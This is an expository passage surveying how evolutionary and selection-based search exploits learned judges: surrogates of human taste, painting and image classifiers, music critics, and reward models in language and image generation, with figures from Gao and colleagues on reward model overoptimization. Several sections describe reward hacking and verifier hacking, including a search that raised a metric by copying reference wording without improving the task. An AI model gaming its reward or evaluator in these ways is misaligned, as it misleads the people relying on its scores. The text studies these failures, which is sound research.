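Evolution ran on 256 formulas for 50 generations, which took about ten minutes. It optimized for both accuracy and a high surrogate score, and returned a set of formulas with different trade-offs between the two. About half of the runs collected at least 100 clicks. A run with exactly 100 clicks would have about 128 evaluations per click, almost the same ratio as in GP-Music's longest runs. Unlike GP-Music's network, which had finished learning before its long runs began, this surrogate kept learning from the formulas that evolution was producing.

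At the end of a run, the student compared formulas from that run with similarly accurate ones from two other kinds of search. One used formula size in place of the personal surrogate, and the other used a general measure of interpretability that earlier researchers had fitted to survey answers from 334 people. The students didn't know which search had produced each formula.

The students had no clear preference at the 50th percentile of the surrogate score, where the formulas were simpler. At the 30th percentile, where the formulas were more complex, they favoured the personal surrogate over the general measure by almost 15% for housing and 10% for credit. They also favoured it over formula size by 20% for housing, but for credit they favoured size by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues describe the overall preference as only marginal.

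Even the largest of these margins may be due to chance. If each of the 49 housing runs contributed one comparison, a margin of 20% would be about 29 choices to 20. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Several comparisons per run would make the evidence somewhat stronger, though choices by the same student aren't independent.

The search showed no obvious sign of exploiting the network. Before each click, the researchers checked which formula the network predicted the student would choose, and the prediction was rarely wrong. This is a better test than accuracy on old data, because the formulas came from the search itself. The highest-scoring formulas they list are also simple, such as x₁₀ − x₁₁, which most people would find easy to read.

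However, the students compared formulas from the 30th and 50th percentiles of the surrogate's range in the final comparison, not those at the top, where a false optimum would be and where exploitation could have been tested most directly. The search also had little room to reach a false optimum, because formulas were limited to 25 components and the second objective favoured accuracy. These restrictions suit a practical tool, but they mean that the result is weak evidence about a long search on the surrogate score alone.

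One housing formula at the 50th percentile contains x₁₂/x₁₂, which equals 1. A student would probably find this term unnecessary or confusing, but the surrogate can't detect the problem because none of its six features records whether part of a formula is redundant. The term makes the formula longer, which gives it no advantage in the search, so it is more likely an accident of evolution than an exploited error. This gap could still cause problems if two formulas had the same six feature values and only one of them made sense.

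The students' surrogates were fairly similar. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the average for a random ranking, the rankings of two students' surrogates differed by about 0.13. The students' rankings differed from the general measure's by about 0.2 and from a ranking by formula size by about 0.25. Virgolin and colleagues conclude that the students largely agreed about interpretability, though some pairs differed much more.

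The method may partly explain the agreement. Every network began with brief training on the general measure, to give it a reasonable starting point before the first clicks, which could explain some of the similarity. The screen also displayed each formula's size, which may have encouraged students to judge by it. The participants were all engineering students who didn't know what the variables stood for, whereas a credit officer might care much more about which variables a formula used than how many.

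### Language models as personal selectors

A language model could stand in for a selector without any training on that person's choices. The program would prompt the model with a description of the person's past choices or stated tastes, along with some candidates, and have it predict which ones the person would pick. This could help with the shortage of judgements, because the model has already learned a great deal about what people like in general. That general knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether the model has learned anything about this particular person.

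In *Comparing Human and LLM Ratings of Music-Recommendation Quality with User Context*, paid participants wrote requests for music, rated the playlists they received, and listed music they liked and disliked. A language model with access to those lists then predicted their ratings, and the researchers compared it with a group of people doing the same task.

The human group is a useful baseline for any personal selector. Strangers can often guess that a playlist is bad, for instance because it ignores the request, so a model can predict many ratings correctly without knowing anything about the listener. Only the accuracy that depends on the listener's own likes and dislikes is evidence that the model has learned their taste. One way to measure that accuracy is to give the model another listener's lists and see how much worse its predictions become.

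The study tested predictions for playlists that a recommendation system had already produced and did not evolve any. A program that evolved candidates to score highly with a language model could find ones that the model overrates for every user. Adding a user's new choices to the prompt is easy, but it wouldn't necessarily correct this error. To test whether it does, the program would have to show the user the candidates the model currently ranks highest, add the user's reactions to the prompt, and check whether the model still ranks the rejected candidates highly.

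## Evolution against trained critics

A critic scores candidates as a surrogate does, but it is trained on something other than one selector's choices, such as famous paintings or labelled photographs. Because no person has to evaluate candidates during a run, researchers have run evolution against critics for many generations. Some of those critics were trained on thousands or even millions of examples. These runs show how a long search can exploit a critic, but two differences limit what they imply about surrogates.

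A surrogate is wrong about an image if it rates the image highly but the selector dislikes it. A network that separates paintings from other images doesn't predict whether anyone will like them, so classing a dull image as a painting is an error only if the image doesn't look like a painting. Each critic therefore has to be checked against its own task. This can be easier than checking a surrogate, because almost anyone can say whether a picture shows a starfish.

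Surrogates and critics also differ in their training data. A surrogate learns from candidates made by the same program that will run the search. A critic trained only on photographs has no data on evolved images, so its errors may begin with the first generation. Such a critic is probably easier to exploit than a surrogate trained on the same amount of data, though surrogates usually have far less.

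### Paintings and evolved images

Baluja and colleagues had tried to teach a network a user's taste, with poor results. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, Machado and colleagues gave their network the more objective task of telling paintings from images made by their own program, NEvAr. The paintings were 3,322 works by 14 artists, including Monet, Klee and Picasso. NEvAr evolves formulas that give each pixel its colour, as Sims's system did, and it supplied 3,500 random images to start with.

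The network didn't receive the pixels. It received 41 measurements of each image, such as the average and spread of each colour channel, how well the image compresses, and its fractal dimension, which describes how its detail changes with scale. It had one output for "painting" (O₁) and another for "made by NEvAr" (O₂), each between 0 and 1. Evolution then tried to raise

fitness = 10 × ((1 + O₁ − O₂)/2)²

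An image passes as a painting if O₁ is at least 0.7 and O₂ at most 0.3, which gives a fitness of 4.9 or more. A fitness of 9.9 requires the outputs to differ by 0.99. During training, the researchers ignored output errors below 0.3, because a network that output only 0 or 1 would give evolution no gradual improvements to select.

Each iteration evolved a population of 50 images for 50 generations. The program then added all 2,500 images to the training set as examples of non-paintings. After the researchers retrained the network, evolution started again from the same initial population. The table shows the fitness of the best image at three points in each iteration and the average share of held-out images that networks of this type misclassified.

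| Iteration | Held-out images misclassified | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Generation 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64% | 9.51 | 9.72 | 9.89 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 8.22 | 9.54 | 9.97 |
| 3 | 0.56% | 6.84 | 9.71 | 9.64 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 9.82 | 9.57 | 9.98 |
| 5 | 0.59% | 1.29 | 1.43 | 9.98 |
| 6 | 0.54% | 1.48 | 9.45 | 9.36 |
| 7 | 0.59% | 7.34 | 7.97 | 8.48 |
| 8 | 0.55% | 7.93 | 9.44 | 9.90 |
| 9 | 0.51% | 1.64 | 9.94 | 10.00 |
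| 10 | 0.59% | 9.84 | 9.12 | 9.80 |
| 11 | 0.56% | 0.09 | 9.88 | 9.97 |

The networks classified more than 99% of the held-out images correctly every time, yet evolution always found images that passed easily. The true error rates may be a little higher, because duplicates of some evolved images appear in both the training and held-out sets. Even so, the error rate of about one in 170 on ordinary images didn't carry over to the images that evolution found over 50 generations of selection.

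Retraining sometimes delayed evolution but never stopped it. In the eleventh iteration, the best fitness stayed below 0.5 for 15 generations, then jumped to 6.58 in the next. An experimenter who stopped at generation 15 would have concluded that the network was now safe to search.

### Two readings of a passing image

Any NEvAr image that the network classifies as a painting is an error by the network's labels, but how much the error matters depends on what the image looks like. Machado and colleagues give two ways for an image to pass. It may resemble the paintings, at least in the features that the network measures, or it may just be unlike the earlier NEvAr images. Because the network has only two categories, it can classify an image unlike either group as a painting.

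They illustrate this with two features, x and y. Paintings cluster around (4, 3) and NEvAr images around (6, 4), so a network can separate them perfectly by classifying everything with x up to 5.5 as a painting. Evolution may then produce an image at (0, 10), which the network accepts because its rule ignores y. The new image scores higher than the earlier NEvAr images as a painting, but it is about 8.1 units from the centre of the paintings, while they were about 2.2 units away.

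The image at (0, 10) then becomes a counter-example, so the next network has to exclude it. Machado and colleagues argue that repeating this must lead, erratically but certainly, to images like the paintings, provided that the network and the evolutionary program can always cope. That is a strong assumption. If each of the 41 features had only a high and a low range, there would be about two trillion combinations, and an iteration tries 2,500 images. A network can rule out many combinations at once by generalizing, but the process may still converge too slowly to help anyone who has time for only a dozen iterations.

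Their results contain examples of the second reading. The random starting images were mostly very simple or very noisy, while the paintings were usually somewhere in between. The fittest images of the first iteration had intermediate complexity, which separates the two sets but doesn't make an image look much like a painting. Machado and colleagues also trained networks on all the images from the eleven iterations to see which evolved images still passed most often. Some were arguably more like paintings than NEvAr's usual output, but they were mainly alike in being unusual. The paintings that failed were also unusual, and included a pencil drawing, a photograph of a sculpture and a stereoscopic work by Dalí.

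The first and eleventh networks also classified three sets of images that had played no part in training.

| Images | Classed as paintings, iteration 1 | Classed as paintings, iteration 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by other artists | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| 947 paintings found by web search | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| 278 favourites from interactive evolution | 18.0% | 10.1% |

Retraining made the network reject more of NEvAr's images, but also more of the masterpieces, where its error rate rose from 0.3% to 3.1%.

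The last row, which matters most for interactive evolution, covers 278 images that students bred with NEvAr and submitted to a gallery because they liked them. The first network classed 50 of them as paintings and the eleventh only 28. Rejecting them was correct, since none of them is a painting, but a surrogate for the students' taste would be useless if it gave low scores to nine out of ten of their favourites. So even a perfect run against this critic would not have tested whether search can satisfy a person.

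### What the network doesn't measure

After the eleventh iteration, Machado and colleagues trained six types of network on the enlarged set. Three types, including the one that had guided evolution, used only measurements of the whole image. The other three also used measurements of five parts of it. Training error had risen significantly since the first iteration in all three whole-image types and in none of the others. The share of held-out images misclassified rose from 1.6% to 2.4% for the smallest whole-image network and fell from 0.48% to 0.41% for the largest network that also used the parts.

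Evolution was rewarded for making whole-image measurements look like a painting's but not for getting the parts right, so the parts still distinguished its images from paintings. This suggests an easy check for surrogates, which is to score the same candidates with a second model that uses different inputs. If the second model gives low scores to candidates that the surrogate rates highly, the search may be exploiting the surrogate.

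A feature that a critic ignores can also go wrong without being exploited. In *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists*, Machado and colleagues scored images with a hand-written formula that ignored colour. It rewarded images that were complex overall but easy to compress with a fractal method, their stand-in for being easy to perceive. Fully automatic runs could not handle colour and tended to converge too early. In one run of 20 generations, a user scored only the populations at generations 5, 11 and 17. Machado and colleagues found that occasional scoring like this kept the colours adequate if the gaps between scorings weren't too long. They judged the pictures themselves, but the result fits the chair-leg example, where short moves between corrections kept a poor surrogate from causing problems.

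### A larger version of the cycle

In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia, Machado and colleagues repeated the cycle with 26,238 artworks, 120 features and 30 evolutionary runs per iteration. They also rewarded images for differing from those already found, so that a run wouldn't fill with copies of one successful image.

The first iteration produced 38,283 images that the network classed as artworks, about a quarter of all those evolved. After retraining, the number fell to 1,426, and only 22 of the 30 runs found any. The number was lowest in the eighth iteration, with 191 images from seven runs, but had risen to 842 by the thirteenth. Counter-examples therefore made the network much harder to exploit but did not prevent exploitation.

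Part of the fall came from narrowing the definition of an artwork. Whenever the network misclassified an artwork as an evolved image during training, the researchers removed that artwork from the set and trained again. They removed about 650 artworks, at first mostly engravings and line drawings, but later also works by Mondrian, Klee and Picasso. A surrogate retrained this way would gradually lose the selector's more unusual favourites.

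Before the sixth iteration, training ended with the critic still classifying 28 evolved images as artworks. The number of passing images then rose from 366 to 1,105, which Correia and colleagues attribute to evolution exploring these remaining errors.

Correia and colleagues considered the first iteration's passing images substantially different from both the artworks and the random images, which fits the second reading. Many were dark, and some had so little contrast that they looked like a single flat colour until someone adjusted the levels. Several of the network's features don't change with contrast, so it could respond to structure that a viewer couldn't see. This is a clear case of exploitation, because a person judges what is visible.

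The other reading also has some support. In the thirteenth iteration, the researchers had to remove four of Monet's paintings of Waterloo Bridge because the network misclassified them as evolved images, and they thought the resemblance was easy to see. They also found many images from the first iteration appealing. On seeing a page of them, one of the researchers asked why the chapter included images bred by users. Correia and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Kowaliw and colleagues in which evolution guided by a classifier produced biomorphs comparable to those that people had bred.

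These impressions don't settle whether quality rose or fell within a run, because nobody scored the images without knowing where they came from. Correia and colleagues planned to test whether people could tell the first iteration's images from user-bred ones. Machado and colleagues had already published a DVD with their book that contains every image from their runs, over 30,000 in all, along with each image's fitness score. A more direct test would have viewers rate images from successive generations without seeing those scores.

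### Critics of music

Spector and Alpern built one of the first learned critics for evolution. The evolved programs played a short jazz response to a short call. An earlier critic had used rules from a jazz textbook, such as a balance between familiar and new notes. In *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure* (1995), they replaced the rules with a neural network that had 192 inputs, 96 hidden units and two outputs. According to Spector, the network learned from a small set of melodies by the saxophonist Charlie Parker.

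Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the high-scoring music did not appeal artistically to its author. Langdon adds that the same had been true of the earlier work, which used a hand-written critic, so the unappealing music is not clear evidence that search exploited the learned one. Evolution may have exploited errors in the network, or the network may have captured too little of what makes a phrase sound good. The network had 192 inputs and only a small set of melodies to learn from, so it could easily have captured too little whether or not search exploited its errors.

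Machado and colleagues use a fixed set of paintings to keep the critic connected to human taste. Some systems have no such connection. Peter Todd and Gregory Werner, known for *Frankensteinian Methods for Evolutionary Music Composition* (1999), warned that if critics evolve alongside the artists without human influence, "the system can rapidly evolve its own unconstrained aesthetics". Machado and colleagues quote this as a main difficulty with co-evolution.

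This drift differs from exploitation because critics that evolve freely have no fixed target against which to measure their errors. Their scores and the music can match perfectly while both move away from what people enjoy. New human choices would limit the drift, as would any fixed set of human work in the critic's training data.

### Images that fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave the clearest demonstration that evolution can exploit a learned judge in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They evolved images to raise the confidence of two image classifiers. One, a version of LeNet, recognized handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94% on test images. The other, AlexNet, had learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its first choice of label was wrong 42.6% of the time.

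The search kept the best image found so far for each class. In every step it picked one of these images, mutated it, and ran the classifier on the result. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which the classifier gave it higher confidence. A low-scoring lizard image could therefore be the ancestor of the best starfish image.

Nguyen and colleagues used two encodings. The direct encoding stored one number for each pixel of a digit image and three for each pixel of a colour image, or 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image. The indirect encoding was a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Changing one connection in the network can alter the whole picture, so this encoding tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Picbreeder uses the same kind of encoding.

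| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digits looked like television static or abstract strokes. With the photograph classifier, the direct encoding failed for most classes but reached at least 99% confidence for 45. The indirect encoding did far better in a quarter as many generations. The same critic can therefore look fairly robust or very fragile depending on how the search represents its candidates. Interactive evolution often uses indirect encodings because people want pictures with some structure.

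The encoding could draw recognizable objects. Picbreeder's users had bred such images with it, and AlexNet's first label for them was often related to the name the user had given. Search found other images because it only needed features that distinguish a class from the others. The winning image for starfish had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but did not show a starfish. Many images repeated the same element, and removing some copies usually lowered the confidence slightly, so selection favored adding more.

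Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because a classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part containing real examples. An image deep inside that region can get near-total confidence without being close to any photograph.

These are false optima, but the experiment doesn't show overoptimization, because true quality was never high enough to fall. The direct runs began with random noise, and most ended with images that people still couldn't recognize. Showing a peak and a fall would require starting with recognizable images, such as those from Picbreeder, and testing whether continued search on the classifier made them harder for people to name.

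A fooling image can also be good by another standard. Nguyen and colleagues submitted some of their fooling images to a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. The classifier was wrong about what the images showed, but a selector who wanted striking abstract images might have liked them.

### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues then tried the remedy that Machado's cycle relies on. They gave each classifier an extra class for fooling images, retrained it with examples, and evolved new images against it.

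Adding fooling images to the training set did not help for digits. Even after the process was repeated up to the fifteenth network, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, evolution still found unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence. For photographs, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but only when the training set included about seven times as many fooling images as there were photographs in an ordinary class.

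Retraining helped with photographs because the network learned to recognize the style of the encoding, which is easy to tell from a photograph. When Nguyen and colleagues showed the retrained network 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the class of fooling images. This defence is reasonable for a photograph classifier but would be useless for a surrogate in interactive evolution, because every candidate comes from the same encoding, including the ones the selector likes. The digit result may be a better guide for surrogates, since Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are harder to tell from digits than from photographs.

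Training several networks helps only to a limited extent. When evolution selected for the average confidence of three networks with different designs, that average still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations. Images evolved on one network also fooled others to some extent. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the images, but both gave it with more than 99% confidence for only 6%. For the digit networks, the figures were 46% and 27%. Some errors are therefore specific to one network and can be reduced by averaging, while others come from the shared training data.

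### Artists and critics that learn together

Soderlund and Blair later obtained more recognizable digits in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*. In each round, a convolutional network learned to give real digits a value near 0 and all earlier evolved images a value near 1. Evolution then searched for one new image with a value below 0.01, which was added to the training set for the next round.

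They compared four ways of retraining, with ten runs of 500 rounds for each. The network either kept its weights between rounds or restarted from random ones, and it trained either on all earlier images or only on those from the last ten rounds. They then tested the final networks on images from other runs. The table gives the average value, as a percentage, for late images from the runs in which the network restarted each round and trained on all earlier images. A higher value means the network was better at recognizing these images as artificial.

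| How the network was retrained | Average value |
|---|---|
| Restarted, last ten rounds | 2.0% |
| Weights kept, last ten rounds | 35.3% |
| Weights kept, all rounds | 60.0% |
| Restarted, all rounds | 62.4% |

Networks that trained only on recent images were much easier to fool. Keeping the weights preserved only some of what they had learned from images no longer in the training set. The active interactive genetic algorithm, which deletes a user's oldest choices to resolve contradictions, could similarly bring back errors the user had already corrected.

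Soderlund and Blair thought that many of their images did look like digits, especially those that also fooled the final networks from other runs. They suggested that their results may differ from Nguyen's because their own method preferred short programs. Short programs tend to draw lines and circles, which resemble 1s and 0s. When they switched to small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the results were mostly geometric patterns that only reminded them of objects and landscapes. Limiting complexity seems to help when the simple candidates are also the right ones, but a designer can't assume that a person will prefer simple candidates.

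### Prompted models as critics

A prompted language model, or a vision-language model for images, can also act as a critic by rating each candidate according to a written instruction. Nguyen's confidence figures are a poor guide to how such a model would behave, because a prompted model can answer that a picture shows nothing in particular. AlexNet lacked that option, since it had to divide 100% of its confidence among 1,000 labels.

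Its greater accuracy on ordinary images is less reassuring, since the network that learned to recognize paintings was also right more than 99% of the time. The rating scale may do more to limit the damage. If the model gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, many candidates may soon score 10, leaving no basis for selecting among them. Programs that use the model's probabilities for each rating get a finer score, which search can keep raising long after a person stops noticing any difference.

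## Measurements on learned reward models

The studies of interactive evolution described so far don't plot the surrogate score against true preference as search goes deeper. Language model researchers published such a plot in 2022, and others have since repeated the measurement with newer models. Related experiments on image generators are the closest to interactive evolution, because some use evolutionary search and their scoring models predict human taste.

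### A model in the place of the person

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated a user with a neural network, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and always chose the one it scored higher. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each smaller model served as a surrogate for the gold model, and they treated the gold model's score as the true preference.

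Gao and colleagues then optimized answers against each surrogate in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with higher surrogate scores. They recorded the surrogate and gold scores throughout, setting the average for unoptimized answers to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold score to 1.

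With both methods, the surrogate score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization in the full sense, measured along the whole run with the surrogate held fixed.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each of the two methods. In the table, R is the average gold score and d is the distance from the starting distribution. The fitted constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. The rows for the peak and the return to zero are calculated from the fitted formulas.

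| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gold score R | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which R is back to 0 | α/β | exp(α/β) |

For best-of-n, the gold score reaches its maximum at a distance of α/2β, though Gao and colleagues give this value as the maximum score itself in one caption. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. Their reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

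These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest surrogate score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score fell and then recovered, although the surrogate score never went down.

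The gold model also correctly preferred the pothole to the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture differences between the gold model and what people want. Their curves measure how well one model approximates another, and human ratings might have peaked earlier, later or not at all.

### What the distance measures

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

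KL = average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)), for answers x drawn from π

Here π₀(x) is the probability of answer x before optimization, and π(x) is its probability afterwards. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If every answer that can occur after optimization is ten times as likely as it was before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

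KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It can be derived by ranking all possible answers by surrogate score and letting u be the fraction that a given answer beats. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. An answer at the very top is therefore n times as likely under best-of-n selection as under a single draw, which contributes log n. Most winners fall a little short of the top, and averaging over them subtracts (n − 1)/n. The result, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

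Losing the whole gain in gold score takes far more samples than reaching the peak. On the fitted best-of-n curve, the gold score returns to zero at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 100, the score would return to zero at about n = 5 million.

The formula is exact only if ties are impossible, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound. For example, a generator that draws each of only two pictures half the time can't move more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from where it started, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a different bound, the average of log((1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p), where p is the generator's original probability of producing the winner. For the two pictures, this gives the correct 0.69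 nats.

### Why the formula doesn't carry over to evolution

The best-of-n formula assumes that the program draws all n candidates independently from the starting distribution. Selection can then make a candidate at most n times as likely as it was at the start. Evolution doesn't have this limit because it varies the winners and selects again, so it can reach candidates that the starting distribution would practically never produce.

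In the chair-leg example, drawing 1,875 designs and keeping the best one amounts to 6.5 nats. Spending the same 1,875 evaluations on 25 generations with large mutations moved the population about 14 standard deviations, or about 100 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10⁴³ draws to go that far. With small mutations, the 25 generations covered only about 5 nats.

In reinforcement learning, as in evolution, each step starts from the result of the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the chair-leg example, doubling the number of generations likewise quadruples the divergence.

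That doesn't mean their curve for reinforcement learning predicts how evolution will behave. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimizers. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the surrogate score, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. An experiment on evolution could use the same plot, as long as its surrogate gives every candidate a fixed score.

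### Model size and the number of comparisons

Larger surrogates were harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues trained surrogates of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons, and β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. Answers from a 6-billion-parameter model started better than those from a 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores for both peaked at almost the same distance.

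More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly than larger models did. Below about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size were barely better than chance. The loss on held-out pairs averaged 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%. If its predictions are well calibrated, a surrogate with a loss of 0.686 picks the preferred answer at most about 56% of the time.

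Training longer on the same comparisons didn't help. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in the gold score, while a single pass through 8,000 did much better. Larger models didn't start improving with noticeably fewer than 2,000 comparisons, although Gao and colleagues note that some of their other internal results contradicted this.

The models in these experiments are now old, and the 2,000 mark may apply only to that generation of models and that training method. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and surrogates of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the surrogates on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each surrogate, they recorded the highest average gold score at any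 n.

This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest surrogate, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, and log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. The trend also held when label noise changed about a third of the preferences.

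### Whether a peak is inevitable

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall outside Gao's original setting, using best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is useful confirmation because the problems have known answers, so measuring success doesn't depend on another model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 as the judge and found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. But a simple quadratic in d had a similar error, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than any exact formula.

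In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were corrupted. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some of the runs with corrupted labels, the gold score peaked and then fell as n grew.

They also made an artificial surrogate that agreed with the true score except among its own highest-scoring answers, which it ranked in reverse order. With only the top 5% reversed, a method that selected less aggressively got a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached about 50. With 50 draws, there is a 92% chance that at least one lands in that top 5%, so an error in a small part of the range can affect almost every choice.

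Khalaf and colleagues list four ways that true preference can respond to stronger selection. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They claim to prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true preference changes direction at most once. They state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true score, and it is false in that general form.

As a counterexample, let u again be an answer's rank by surrogate score, and suppose the true score is 1 when u is between 0.9 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true score is 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 20, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds if the true score, plotted against the surrogate's ranking, has at most one turning point. Checking this for a person's taste requires asking them about candidates across the whole range,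 so an experimenter who sees a fall can't be sure that it is permanent.

A surrogate score can also rise without any change in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a result from Wahi (2026), in which a search mutated the instructions given to a language model. One mutation raised the score for matching the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying their wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

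### Searching the noise of an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. With a suitable sampling method, the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. The noise can therefore serve as a genotype and the picture as its phenotype. A program can then search for noise that leads to high-scoring pictures without changing the model.

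*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, using three learned scores. An aesthetic predictor estimates how people would rate a picture's visual quality, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash separately graded pictures from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt and originality.

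The table gives results for 200 prompts. For each prompt, the search generated about 96 pictures and kept the highest-scoring one, which amounts to best-of-n at about 3.6 nats.

| Score that guided the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
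| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |

Searching on either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. They suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives high scores to highly stylized pictures that stray from the prompt, while CLIPScore gives high scores to pictures that match the prompt, even when their visual quality is lower. The losses were only about 2%, however, and the overall grade rose in every case.

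The result can be worse than the overall grade suggests for a user who cares about one particular quality. On a second benchmark, which tests whether pictures show the right colours, shapes and arrangements, searching on the aesthetic score lowered five of the six measures. Textures fell most, from 0.629 to 0.583. Searching on ImageReward raised all six. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't penalize a picture that doesn't match it, just as TAU could never learn that a user dislikes drawings near the edge of the screen.

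The disagreement can also affect a whole set of pictures. In an earlier test without text prompts, Ma and colleagues selected the pictures that a classifier assigned most confidently to the intended class. Each picture was a good example of its class, but the set became much less varied as the search grew. In interactive evolution, the selector would see a screen of near-duplicates, even if they liked each one.

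*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), a later comparison of search on a different type of image generator, similarly reports the least hacking with ImageReward and with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found by search may be adversarial examples that fool the scoring model, and suggests using them to train a better one.

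Ma and colleagues report results for each of the three scores only before search and after a fixed amount of it, so their table can't show whether quality peaked somewhere in between. Best-of-n limits how much search can lower quality, because it returns only pictures that the generator could have produced at the first attempt. Ma and colleagues give this as the reason that quality didn't collapse.

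### Evolving the noise

Evolution can leave that safe region, as *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) explains. Random noise vectors with many dimensions almost always have about the same length, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere, and the generator works properly only near that surface. Averaging two unrelated noise vectors produces a child about 29% shorter, while adding fresh noise of full strength to a parent produces one about 41% longer. The generator does not normally start from noise of either length, so the pictures can get worse.

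Some operators avoid this. Uniform crossover copies each number from one parent or the other, which leaves the length almost unchanged. Jajal and colleagues also evolved rotations of a single noise vector, which can't change its length. These choices keep the generator working, but they don't make the score more accurate. The scoring model can still overrate a picture generated from ordinary noise.

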